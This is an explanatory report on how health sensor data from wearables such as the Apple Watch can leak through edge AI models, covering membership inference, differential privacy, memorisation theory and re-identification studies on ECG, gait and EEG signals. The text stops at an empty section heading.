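# Privacy leakage from health sensor data in edge AI, and the trade-off with sharing data to improve models

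## How health sensor data passes through an AI model on a device

Edge AI runs artificial-intelligence models on devices close to the people who use them, instead of in a distant data centre. In health care, the device may be a watch, a skin patch, a brain-wave headband, a phone or a bedside monitor. It processes health sensor data, which are recordings of the body over time, such as the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram, or ECG), the pulse measured with light (photoplethysmography, or PPG), movement and blood glucose. Because the model runs on the device, the recording can in principle stay there. In practice, parts of it go to a backup, to a doctor or an app, and to the manufacturer, whose engineers want recordings from real wearers to build a better model.

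Nobody has an exact count of these devices. The closest available for regulated products in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices, which had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). The list is a poor guide to wearables. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries and cardiovascular devices for only 154. The FDA compiles the list by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026) and has warned that it is not exhaustive. The list also leaves out much fitness-tracking software, because the agency often expects no premarket application for software that supports general wellness (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

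Roughly four in ten US adults have a smartwatch with a heart sensor, and most wear it nearly every day. Pew Research Center's *About 4 in 10 U.S. adults have a smartwatch* (2026) puts smartwatch ownership at 37% in February 2026. Rock Health's *What's your score*, which draws on a December 2025 survey of 8,000 adults, puts ownership of any wearable at 46%, and at 57% when other connected devices such as glucose monitors and smart scales are included. TechTarget reports from the same survey that 93% of wearable owners have a smartwatch, which implies about 43% of all adults, and that 83% of owners wear their device at least five days a week.

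### From the wrist to the phone

This section uses the Apple Watch's ECG feature as an example because Apple has publicly described most of the steps. *Using Apple Watch for Arrhythmia Detection* (Apple, 2020) describes two ways the watch senses the heart. Green lights and light detectors on its back measure the pulse of blood in the wrist, without any action by the wearer. For an ECG, the wearer opens an app and rests a finger of the other hand on the crown for 30 seconds. This closes a circuit through the body from finger to wrist, and the watch records a trace similar to lead I, one of the twelve views in a hospital ECG. At this point, the only copy of the data is the raw samples in the watch's memory. Only the watch's software, or someone who has taken control of it, can read them.

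Feature extraction then reduces the samples to a form a classifier can use. For the pulse, the feature is a tachogram, a plot of the times between heartbeats, which the watch captures every two to four hours if the wearer keeps still enough. If a tachogram is irregular, the watch collects them more often, up to once every 15 minutes, and it sends a notification if five out of six are irregular within 48 hours. Apple does not publish its ECG algorithm. Other systems use an encoder, a model that turns a stretch of signal into a short list of numbers called an embedding. In either case, the device now holds a second, smaller copy of the data. This copy may still carry traits of the person it came from, even if it is an embedding that no cardiologist could read. It may also remain on the device after use. For example, the Health app on the wearer's iPhone can display the beat-to-beat measurements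 behind an alert.

During inference, the trained model produces its answer, called a label. For the ECG, the label can be normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation (AFib, an irregular beating of the heart's upper chambers and a leading cause of stroke), a high or low heart rate, a poor recording, or inconclusive. Innolitics' *K201525*, a record of the FDA's October 2020 clearance, reports a sensitivity of 98.5% for AFib and a specificity of 99.3% for normal rhythm in a trial with 546 people. The label is a third copy, and although it is only a few characters long, an insurer or an employer could use it without medical training.

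Running the model locally improves privacy because the recording need not cross a network and an attacker has to target the device itself, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers. It also gives every wearer a copy of the model. Developers try to protect these models with isolated software or a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, but the review cites numerous studies in which researchers got past these protections.

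Next, the waveform, the average heart rate, the label and any symptoms the wearer entered go to the Health app. This is the fullest copy so far and the one with the most readers. The phone encrypts it and cuts off access ten minutes after locking. Records that arrive while the phone is locked stay in temporary encrypted files until it is next unlocked. Other apps need the wearer's permission for each type of data. An app without permission to read gets the same empty result it would get if there were no data, so its developer cannot infer from a refusal that the wearer is tracking, say, a heart condition. An app with permission can read data of that type from every source, and Apple does not control what the app sends to its own servers.

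Wearers can create more copies by exporting the whole database, sharing a summary with relatives, or saving an ECG as a PDF. Apple's *Health App & Privacy* (February 2026) warns that a hospital may keep what a patient shared with it even after the patient withdraws access. iCloud, Apple's online storage, backs up its users' health data by default, though Apple cannot read the synced data if the account has two-factor authentication and reasonably recent software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reviewed ten makers of wearables in July 2026 and found that only Apple offered end-to-end encryption, which keeps the company from reading what it stores. Most of the others encrypt data in transit and in storage but can still see and use it.

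### From the phone to the maker and back

Devices also keep diagnostic logs, which record how their features perform. Wearers who switch on Apple's improvement programme send these logs to the company. Apple's *Improve Health & Activity & Privacy* (October 2026) lists what they include. For the ECG app, they include the number of recordings, the time between them, the results and the associated symptoms. They also cover age, sex, height, weight, approximate location and the make-up of the database on the phone, and may include raw sensor data, such as data from the pulse sensor. Apple states that none of this is personal data and that the device may combine it into a non-identifying form before sending it. Whether a log with age, weight, location and a timeline of heart symptoms could identify someone depends on who holds it and what else they know. For the parallel programme covering medical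 records, Apple acknowledges in *Improve Health Records & Privacy* that its filter may miss identifiable data, and promises to delete any such data.

A device can also adapt its model to the wearer by training it further on that person's own recordings, for example so that it stops flagging a harmless irregularity in their heart rhythm. Apple's account of the ECG app doesn't include this step, so its use there is hypothetical. The adapted model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) reflect the wearer's heart in particular, although the model contains no waveform. Someone who can read the model file, or feed the model test signals and study its outputs, may be able to learn something about the wearer's heart.

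A maker that wants to improve the model for everybody can collect either recordings or model updates. Collecting recordings creates a central archive within reach of the company's engineers, its storage contractors, and any intruder. In federated learning, which collects updates instead, many devices or hospitals train one shared model while the raw data stays where it is. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) describes the cycle. A server sends out the current model, each device trains it on local data and returns only the update (the change in the parameters), and the server averages the updates and sends the result out for another round. This avoids a central archive of recordings, but the server's operator now holds a stream of updates, each computed from one person's data.

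The manufacturer uses the contributions to retrain the model, then sends the new version to every user's watch. Data from everyday use is attractive because Apple's development studies for the pulse algorithm covered 2,300 control subjects and more than 500 people with AFib, far fewer people than now wear the watch. US regulation has made releasing updates easier by letting a manufacturer describe planned changes to a model when it first applies for clearance and make them later without a new application. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. A model can retain traces of its training data, so an ordinary update can carry traces of contributors' health data to strangers' devices, even though it doesn't look like a transfer of health data.

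### Accidental and intentional leaks

A leak occurs when information about a person's body or health reaches someone whom that person did not knowingly allow to have it. By this definition, a wearer who joins Apple's programme has not suffered a leak, though the programme creates a copy of the data that could later leak. If the maker gives a wearer's data to police under a subpoena, that is a leak unless the wearer agreed to it, even if the subpoena is lawful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A survey on security and privacy issues in wearable health monitoring devices*, divide breaches into direct ones, from the cloud server or the device, and indirect ones, where someone infers a private fact from the sensor signal. Deliberate and accidental leaks should also be distinguished, because their remedies differ.

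Accidental leaks come from engineering, as when someone leaves a storage server open to the internet or a log meant for counting crashes records a name. Memorisation is a subtler accident, in which a model meant to learn only general patterns also retains details of individual records. Intentional leaks include transmission to third parties that the maker never disclosed, the sale of data, theft of a database and attacks on a device or model. A leak can be both accidental and intentional, as when someone deliberately extracts a record that the model's engineers may not have known it had memorised.

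Four kinds of inference matter most. Re-identification links a record with the name removed to a name or a known person, for example by matching an anonymous ECG to a named one. Membership inference works out whether a given person's data helped to train a model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reveals the person's diagnosis if developers trained the model only on cancer patients. Model inversion uses a trained model or its outputs to reconstruct inputs, or to infer hidden attributes of the people behind them. Gradient inversion reconstructs the data a device used to compute the update it sends during shared training. Federated learning therefore removes the central archive of data but makes gradient inversion possible. Knolle and colleagues note that it also does nothing to prevent membership inference on the finished model.

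### How researchers score an attack

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records from their training data than about new ones, and a membership attack uses that difference to give each person a score. For example, three members (people whose data trained the model) might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, while three non-members score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the attack AUC (area under the curve) is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0. Medical researchers use the same measure, called the diagnostic AUC, for how well a model separates sick people from healthy ones. A high diagnostic AUC is good for patients, but a high attack AUC is bad for them because it means an attacker can better tell whose data trained the model.

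An attack's AUC is an average over pairs of members and non-members, so it can be close to chance even when the attack reliably identifies a few members. For example, an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members might score 20 of the members above every non-member and do no better than guessing on the other 980. Its AUC would be 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, where guessing would give 0.5. If the threshold is set so that only one non-member scores above it, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 21 members also score above it, made up of the 20 exposed members and one more by chance. The true-positive rate is then 2.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and 21 of the 22 people the attack identifies are members. Researchers fix the false-positive rate low because an attacker wants accusations to be right, and because even a 0.1% rate produces a thousand false alarms among a million non-members.

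The example is artificial, but Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern across medical datasets that included ECGs. Attacks succeeded almost perfectly on a few patients, even though the aggregate attack AUC was close to that of random guessing. Some ECG patients remained highly exposed when the attacker had only lead I of their recording, which is roughly what a watch produces.

### Why the most useful data is also the most revealing

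In Apple's own tests, its ECG algorithm failed to classify 92.5% of recordings from people with bigeminy, a rhythm in which every second beat comes early. Among recordings from people with frequent premature beats from the heart's lower chambers, it left 48.8% unclassified and labelled 24.1% of the rest as AFib. To improve results for these wearers, the engineers need recordings from people with unusual heart rhythms, since another thousand ordinary heartbeats would probably do little.

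People with unusual health records face the greatest privacy risk when they share them, because those records are easier to recognise and a model may be more likely to memorise them. The evidence on memorisation in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* concerns text, where models memorise rare and unique sequences far more often than common ones, so it applies to heart signals only by analogy. Knolle and colleagues found more direct evidence in medical datasets, where groups with few patients in the training data were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the result of training, but it is likely to reduce the influence of those same rare records the most.

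Encryption creates a similar conflict, because a company that cannot read its customers' recordings cannot train on them centrally. The EFF wants every maker to offer end-to-end encryption, but accepts that encryption makes some AI features harder to build.

How much patients benefit in return for sharing their data is often unknown. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Developers usually justify collecting more data by citing a higher diagnostic AUC, which is much easier to demonstrate than longer survival.

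## What theory says a trained model must reveal

Mathematics can partly answer what a trained model reveals about its contributors, and the answer applies equally to heart signals, X-rays and shopping records. Theorists mostly study membership inference, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes as the most general form of leakage from training data. An attacker who can extract someone's ECG from a model can also tell that the model trained on it, so a training method that defeats membership inference also defeats this kind of extraction.

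### The membership game

Suppose a developer trains model A on a set of heart recordings that includes one from a patient called Anna, and model B on the same set without hers. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of the models, gives it to the attacker along with Anna's recording and diagnosis, and asks which model it is. Knolle and colleagues use this version in their audit of medical models. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a single model instead, and the coin decides whether the attacker gets a recording from inside or outside its training set. In both versions, the attacker already has the recording and learns only whether the developer used it, which could reveal, for example, that the patient attended a heart-failure clinic.

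Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in random order, so each retraining of model A or model B gives a slightly different confidence in Anna's diagnosis. The attacker therefore has to compare two overlapping ranges of confidence. To estimate them, the attacker trains stand-ins called shadow models on similar data, some with Anna's recording and some without. Raw confidences bunch up just below 100%, so attackers usually convert each confidence p into the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values into roughly a bell curve. As *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) explains, the standard attack fits a separate pair of curves for each recording. For Anna's recording, one curve has the mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in of the scores from models trained with it, and the other has the mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out of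 the scores from models trained without it.

The attacker then queries the real model for a score and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. This is the likelihood ratio, and the attacker answers "member" if it exceeds a chosen threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same score catches more members at the same false-positive rate. The lemma covers only tests on that score, so a better attack may exist. The ideal test would compare whole distributions of models, which nobody can calculate.

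For example, suppose the mean score is 3 with Anna's recording and 1 without it, and both standard deviations are 1. Those means correspond to confidences of about 95% and 73%. If the real model gives a score of 3, that score is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with her recording as without it, which is fairly strong evidence that the model trained on it. A score of 2 is equally likely in both cases, so it gives the attacker no evidence either way.

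The attacker compares Anna's score with other scores for the same recording because some recordings are easy to classify. Any competent model gives high confidence to a textbook normal rhythm, so an attack that flags every high-confidence recording will flag many non-members. When Carlini and colleagues tried this cruder attack on an image classifier, the highest-confidence 1% of its guesses were right only 48% of the time.

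The same four numbers give the attack AUC for a single recording. Take one score from a model trained with the recording and one from a model trained without it. Their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out², and the attack AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

attack AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In Anna's case the fraction is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, which gives an attack AUC of about 0.92. If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance of correctly identifying her as a member is about 37%. Had her recording raised the mean only from 1 to 1.1, the attack AUC would be 0.53 and that chance about 1.3%. (The formula assumes that a higher score always points towards membership. When the two standard deviations differ, the likelihood-ratio test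 can do slightly better.)

A recording's exposure therefore depends on how much it changes the model, compared with the random variation between training runs. One normal heartbeat among thousands of near-identical ones changes it very little, but a single unusual rhythm may change the model's answer. Developers can get a rough warning without running an attack by comparing the model's error on new data with its error on training data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack's success closely tracks the ratio between the two.

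### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy covers every attack at once, including those that nobody has invented yet. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the standard definition. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs:

P(training on D gives an output in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives an output in S) + δ

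The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. A second number, δ, allows small exceptions to this limit. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

A survey method from 1965 shows what a privacy budget means. A researcher asks people whether they have a history of atrial fibrillation, and each person tosses a coin in private before answering. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes or no depending on the second toss. People with the condition say yes three-quarters of the time and people without it a quarter of the time. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who has the condition, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. A single answer doesn't prove whether someone has the condition, but the researcher can still estimate how common it is.

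The limit on membership attacks follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If Anna's recording was in the training data, the probability of getting a model in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives the inequality that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use:

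true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table shows what this allows when δ is small enough to ignore. Its last column uses a related bound from *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) on the gap between the two rates.

| Privacy budget ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest success rate in the coin-toss game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
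| 4 | 55% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 10, the inequality alone gives a bound of 220 times 100%, so it sets no limit. The figure in the table comes from applying the definition to the answer "non-member" instead.

Nothing that anyone later does to the model can weaken the guarantee, unless they use the private data again. This suits edge devices, because a maker can compress a protected model to fit on a watch without using any more of the privacy budget. Developers obtain the guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise during training, which usually reduces accuracy.

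Differential privacy protects people only from the consequences of contributing their data. If a model learns that a certain waveform signals atrial fibrillation, anyone who has a patient's ECG can run the model on it and learn the diagnosis, whether or not the patient contributed data. Cyffers argues that no privacy framework is likely to offer a meaningful guarantee when the model predicts exactly the fact a person wants to hide.

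### One recording or one person

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and developers can choose what counts as a record. The narrowest choice is *event-level privacy*, in which a record is a single event or row. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this term in a glossary entry that draws on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). The alternative is to treat everything one person contributed as one record.

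Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, recommend ε = 4 for clinical use and say that this protects a single recording, not the patient. The difference is small for most people in their dataset, because 18,885 patients supplied 21,799 recordings. It would be larger for someone wearing an Apple Watch, whose schedule for tachograms could produce 6 to 12 a day.

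Suppose a wearer contributes ten recordings and the developer protects each at ε = 1. Removing one recording can change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of e, so removing all ten can change it by up to a factor of e¹⁰. The wearer's overall guarantee is therefore ε = 10, which by the table guarantees almost nothing. The allowance for exceptions, δ, also grows. With the formula in *Differentially Private Stream Processing at Scale* (2023), a δ of one in 100,000 for each recording becomes about 0.13 for the wearer.

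This conversion is pessimistic. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that calculations based only on the per-record guarantee are generally loose and that analyzing the noise directly gives a tighter bound. When the noise follows a bell curve, the guarantee depends on the distance between the attacker's two curves, and ten records increase that distance at most tenfold. For a single release with noise set to give ε = 1 and δ of one in 100,000, the distance is about 0.27 standard deviations for one recording and up to 2.7 for ten. At a 1% false-positive rate, the highest possible true-positive rate rises from about 2% to about 64%, which is well below 99.99% but still leaves wearers with little protection. Recordings from one heart are also much alike, so they probably push the model in similar directions and come closer to the worst case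 than ten unrelated records would.

The problem also occurs in practice. Knolle and colleagues found that attacks on some patients exceeded the limit implied by per-record protection at ε = 1. They scored each patient by their most exposed recording, because identifying one recording is enough to reveal that the patient took part.

Privacy budgets also add up when a company repeatedly uses the same person's data. Cyffers recounts that Apple advertised a budget of 1 for its first deployment of differential privacy but allowed 16 per day, so within days the total was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

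A developer can avoid the multiplication by keeping only one recording per person, which *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* describes as typical practice. For a watch, this would discard most of the data, perhaps including the only recording of an intermittent arrhythmia. Protecting the whole person keeps more data but is harder. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (2023) notes that many basic private learning methods assume one example per person, and that one general way of converting them works only if each person has enough data to learn the task alone. Customers therefore learn very little from a low advertised ε unless the maker states whether it applies to each recording or to each person.

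### Why a model may need to memorise rare cases

Differential privacy limits how much a model can leak, but there is also an argument that a model must leak something if its developers want the best possible accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that for some kinds of data, a model cannot come close to the best achievable accuracy unless it memorises individual training examples. He measures memorisation as the probability that the model gives an example's recorded label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it isn't. If a model labels Anna's rhythm correctly 95% of the time with her recording and 30% of the time without it, the score is 0.65. A membership attacker looks for the same kind of gap to infer whether her recording was in the training data.

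A watch maker might have 50,000 labelled recordings, one of which shows a rhythm found nowhere else in the set. If about one wearer in 50,000 has this rhythm, a model that learns it would benefit about 20 people among a million users. But the pattern might instead have come from a loose strap and never recur, in which case learning it helps nobody. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a developer who wants the highest average accuracy has to let the model memorise both, which exposes some contributors for no benefit. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the same point about mislabelled and low-quality records, which look just like the useful rare ones.

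Feldman calculates how much accuracy a model must lose if it doesn't memorise one-off examples, meaning those whose type of case appears exactly once in the training data. The model's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of one-off examples it gets wrong, where τ₁ is the expected frequency of such a type in the whole population. In his worked example, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 types of case, with ten possible labels. The second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

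He also shows that differential privacy causes this loss of accuracy. If ten diagnoses are equally likely and nothing else in the data helps to choose between them, a model trained with ε = 1 can match the recorded diagnosis of a rhythm that appears only once in the data at most e × 10% ≈ 27% of the time. This limit holds even if the guarantee protects only the diagnosis and not the waveform.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, types of case that each occur about once in n examples, where n is the number of training examples, must together make up a sizeable part of the population. Otherwise, a model that does not memorise loses almost no accuracy. Second, the right label for a one-off example must not be predictable from the rest of the data. Third, learning one example must improve the model's answers on others of the same type.

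For heart rhythms, the second assumption looks the weakest. Because hearts share a physiology, a model that has learned to recognise early beats may work out the alternating pattern of bigeminy without memorising anyone's recording. Feldman's own evidence comes mostly from images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites later theoretical support but says it is unclear how far the results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features, in which case forbidding memorisation could reduce accuracy more than Feldman calculated. Knolle and colleagues see their findings as support for his theory and conclude that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for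 rare diseases. Their evidence that small groups are often overrepresented among the most exposed records fits the theory well, but a theorem with these assumptions does not show that the trade-off is inevitable.

More data can ease the conflict. In another of Feldman's calculations, there are 5,000 types of case and the developer caps the memorisation score at 0.5. The cap adds 3.5 percentage points to the error with 10,000 examples but only 1.5 points with 50,000, because more types then appear several times. A minority group with a fifth as much data as the majority can therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy from the same cap. The improvement depends on the new data covering the same types of case. With 25,000 types and 50,000 examples, the cap adds 3.1 points. A maker that recruits more wearers will probably find new rare types along with more examples of the old ones. Extra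 recordings from the only wearer with a rare rhythm don't solve the problem either, because all the examples of that rhythm still come from her.

Public pretraining might also avoid this problem. A developer trains first on public recordings, which use none of the privacy budget, and uses private ones only for the final adjustments. If the public data contain enough examples of a rare rhythm, the model doesn't need to memorise a wearer's recording to recognise it. But if only one patient in the public data has the rhythm, the model may memorise that patient's recording instead. Cyffers objects that the public and private datasets overlap in many of the published tests, so the results overstate how well the private stage works. She adds that the approach favours large models that people cannot run on their own devices. A watch could then have to send recordings to someone else's server, which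 running the model locally was meant to avoid.

### Worst cases and actual leakage

A differential privacy bound has to hold for the worst possible dataset and the best possible attacker, so it can be far above what a particular model leaks. Erlingsson and colleagues report that, for the same model trained on shopping records, the simplest analysis gave an ε of 8,421 and a more refined one gave 10. Their attack on the model had a true-positive rate of 7.8% at a false-positive rate of 5%, which by the inequality above shows only that ε was at least ln(7.8/5) ≈ 0.44. The true value lay between 0.44 and 10. Attacks have improved since 2019, and a modern one might well raise the lower figure.

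The choice of formula also matters at low false-positive rates. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) applies two valid bounds to the same training runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One limits the true-positive rate to 10.1%, and the other limits it to less than 1%. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* notes that its own bound is exact for some models, but that no attacker can reach it for others.

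A weak guarantee against membership inference may still offer some protection against reconstruction, because the attacker must pick the right answer from a vast number of possibilities. Cyffers extends the coin-toss survey to a choice among 3,790 emoji, and a quarter of the answers are wrong even when ε is about 9.3. A heart recording has far more than 3,790 possible values, so a value of ε that does little to hide Anna's participation might still keep an attacker from rebuilding her ECG.

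Feldman's theorem concerns models that approach the best achievable accuracy, and the model on a real watch may fall well short of that. Such a model might memorise less than the theorem requires, or far more if its developer was careless. The theorem doesn't measure how much a particular model has memorised, so someone has to attack the model to find out.

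## Experiments that identify people from sensor signals and device outputs

An attacker who obtains sensor recordings does not need to attack a model. Hospitals and universities publish heart, movement and brain recordings with the names removed, partly so that others can train models on them, and wearables send out data ranging from full waveforms to one-word labels. Researchers have tested whether an outsider can link such data to a named person or work out what the wearer was doing.

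### Why a heartbeat or a walk can identify someone

A signal can identify a person if it varies more between people than within one person from day to day. The shape of an ECG depends on the anatomy of the heart, the paths its electrical signal takes and the nerves that regulate it. A pulse wave also reflects the blood vessels it has travelled through, and gait reflects a person's build and habits. Unlike fingerprints, these signals all change with illness, age, tiredness and the position of the sensor.

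Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, convert each second of wrist movement during walking into 432 numbers. They plot the acceleration at every instant against the acceleration 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier, and count the points in each square of a 12-by-12 grid for each delay. They then fit a statistical model to learn which combinations of numbers are typical of each person.

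The first identifications by ECG date from 2001, in studies of five to 20 people, according to *Heartbeats in the Wild* (2020). A systematic review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023), covered 72 studies of identifying people from sensor signals. Of the 57 that reported how often they identified the right person, 53 had success rates of 86% to 100%. The shortest recordings that sufficed ranged from one second to five minutes.

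Those figures come from conditions that make identification easy, as Chikwetu and colleagues acknowledge. Only four of the 72 studies had 100 or more participants. Most collected their data in one session or over a short period, and the researchers in every study had a complete list of participants. The review therefore shows that signals differ between people, but not that an attacker could find one patient in a national database a year later.

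### How a linkage attack on ECGs works

In a linkage attack, the attacker uses a recording of a known person, perhaps from a leaked medical file or a telehealth service, to train a model to recognise that person's signal. The attacker then runs the model on a "de-identified" dataset and looks for a match. Since the model won't have been trained on most people in the dataset, the attacker also needs a confidence threshold below which the model outputs "unknown" instead of the closest candidate.

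Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tested linkage attacks on five public datasets. They report 109 participants, but the datasets they list add up to 106: 47 from a collection of arrhythmia recordings, 22 from one of dangerous ventricular rhythms, 15 from one of heart failure and 22 from two general collections.

The researchers converted every recording to 250 samples a second and cut it into eight-second windows. Their matcher is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. It divides each window into 100 short pieces and learns which relationships between pieces, near or far apart, help tell people apart. It then estimates the probability that the window came from each known person. In the main scenario, the attacker has partial knowledge, meaning they have samples from some of the people in the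 dataset but do not know in advance which test recordings belong to those people.

The headline accuracy is 85%, but results varied across scenarios, from 74% when the attacker had partial knowledge to 86% when the attacker could train on the whole dataset. Adding artificial noise to the recordings reduced accuracy only to 72%. The widely quoted error rate of about 14% comes from a threshold of 0.05, the highest tested. At that threshold, the attack mistook 15.6% of unknown people for known ones and missed 12.8% of known people, for an overall error of 14.2%. At a threshold of 0.01, the overall error was 38.1%.

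In Wang and colleagues' results, false matches and missed matches both fall each time the threshold rises. This is odd, because a higher threshold makes the model reject more correct candidates as well as incorrect ones, so missed matches should increase. The paper doesn't explain the result.

Even the best setting would produce mostly false matches in a large dataset. If a hospital published recordings from 10,000 people and an attacker had samples from 100 of them, the attack would recognise at most 87 of the 100 at the error rates above. It would also wrongly match about 1,544 of the other 9,900, so only about one match in 19 would be right. An attacker with other information, such as the target's age, could discard many of the false matches.

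The attacker's samples also came from the same datasets as the targets. A real attacker would more likely have a watch recording and try to match it to a hospital recording. Because the five datasets used different equipment and mostly different kinds of patients, the matcher may have partly learned to recognise the dataset instead of the person. The same concern applies to higher figures from similar tests. Aguelal and Palmieri (2025), in *Ecg de-anonymization*, report an average matching accuracy of 97.22% on the 47-person arrhythmia dataset, compared with 81.9% for the best earlier attack. They found consistent results on two other datasets.

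### Larger groups and later days

*Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* provides the best evidence on the effect of group size, using 864,283 hospital ECGs from 72,455 people. The study trained a network to measure how different two ECGs are, then tested whether it could match one ECG from a patient to another from the same patient in a larger set. The table compares the network's success rates with those of Koffman and colleagues' standard method, which they applied to US health survey participants who wore a wrist sensor for a week.

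| Candidates | ECG: another recording of the same patient | Walking: training and test data from the same days | Walking: test data from a later day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 78% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | 11% |
| About 10,000 | 45% | 5.5% | 0.03% |

With 20,000 candidates, the ECG method still found the right record 40% of the time, compared with 0.005% for random guessing. That is a serious risk for a hospital archive. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because every set contained exactly one correct match. A real attacker wouldn't know whether the target's record was there.

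Identifying people from how they walk becomes much less accurate as the number of people grows and when the test data come from a later day. Koffman and colleagues used only three minutes of walking from each person. Even though all the data came from the same week and the same type of device, testing on a later day cut the success rate among 100 people from 78% to 28%. With 30 minutes per person, the later-day rate rose to 59%. Better models raised the success rate for all 10,770 people from 0.03% to 5.2%, which is still too low to identify individuals reliably, but they may be useful for narrowing a list of candidates. On a later day, one version of the model placed the right person among its top 108 candidates 32% of the time.

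Those results are hard to reconcile with *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, which calls identification from routine movements "a current reality". The article relies on WristPrint, a study that found identifying patterns in wrist movement during walking, exercise and even stationary activities. Both can be right if the article's claim applies to small groups. A company with 100 employees in a wellness programme can recognise someone much more easily than a stranger with data from a national survey can.

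ECGs seem to identify people for longer than walking patterns do, but researchers have often tested them within a single session. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) warns that excellent results from one session may be partly due to the electrodes, posture and heart rate hardly changing. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), which tested about 20,000 people, summarises earlier work as showing that ECGs can still identify people after months or years, but with more difficulty. The review in *The Lancet Digital Health* includes a system that still recognised people almost perfectly after six months, but it was tested on only five firefighters.

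Brain signals have held up well across sessions. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, studied electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their 54 volunteers imagined hand movements in two separate sessions. The identifying feature was how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes rose and fell together. An attack trained on one session named the right person for 90.8% of individual trials in the other, compared with 1.85% for guessing. The volunteers wore laboratory equipment and did the same task both times, so a consumer headband might give weaker results. (The paper's main purpose is to test a way of removing identity from the signal.)

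There is less evidence on whether the pulse can identify people, although nearly every smartwatch measures it. Chikwetu and colleagues found only four suitable PPG studies. Newer work mostly concerns security features that benefit the wearer. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) reports 95.5% balanced accuracy with 33 people, but its system checks whether two devices are measuring the same person at the same moment. The result therefore doesn't show that a pulse recorded today would identify someone next year. To use this method, an attacker would need a second recording from the same minutes, such as a video from which software can extract the target's pulse.

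### Are unusual hearts easier to find?

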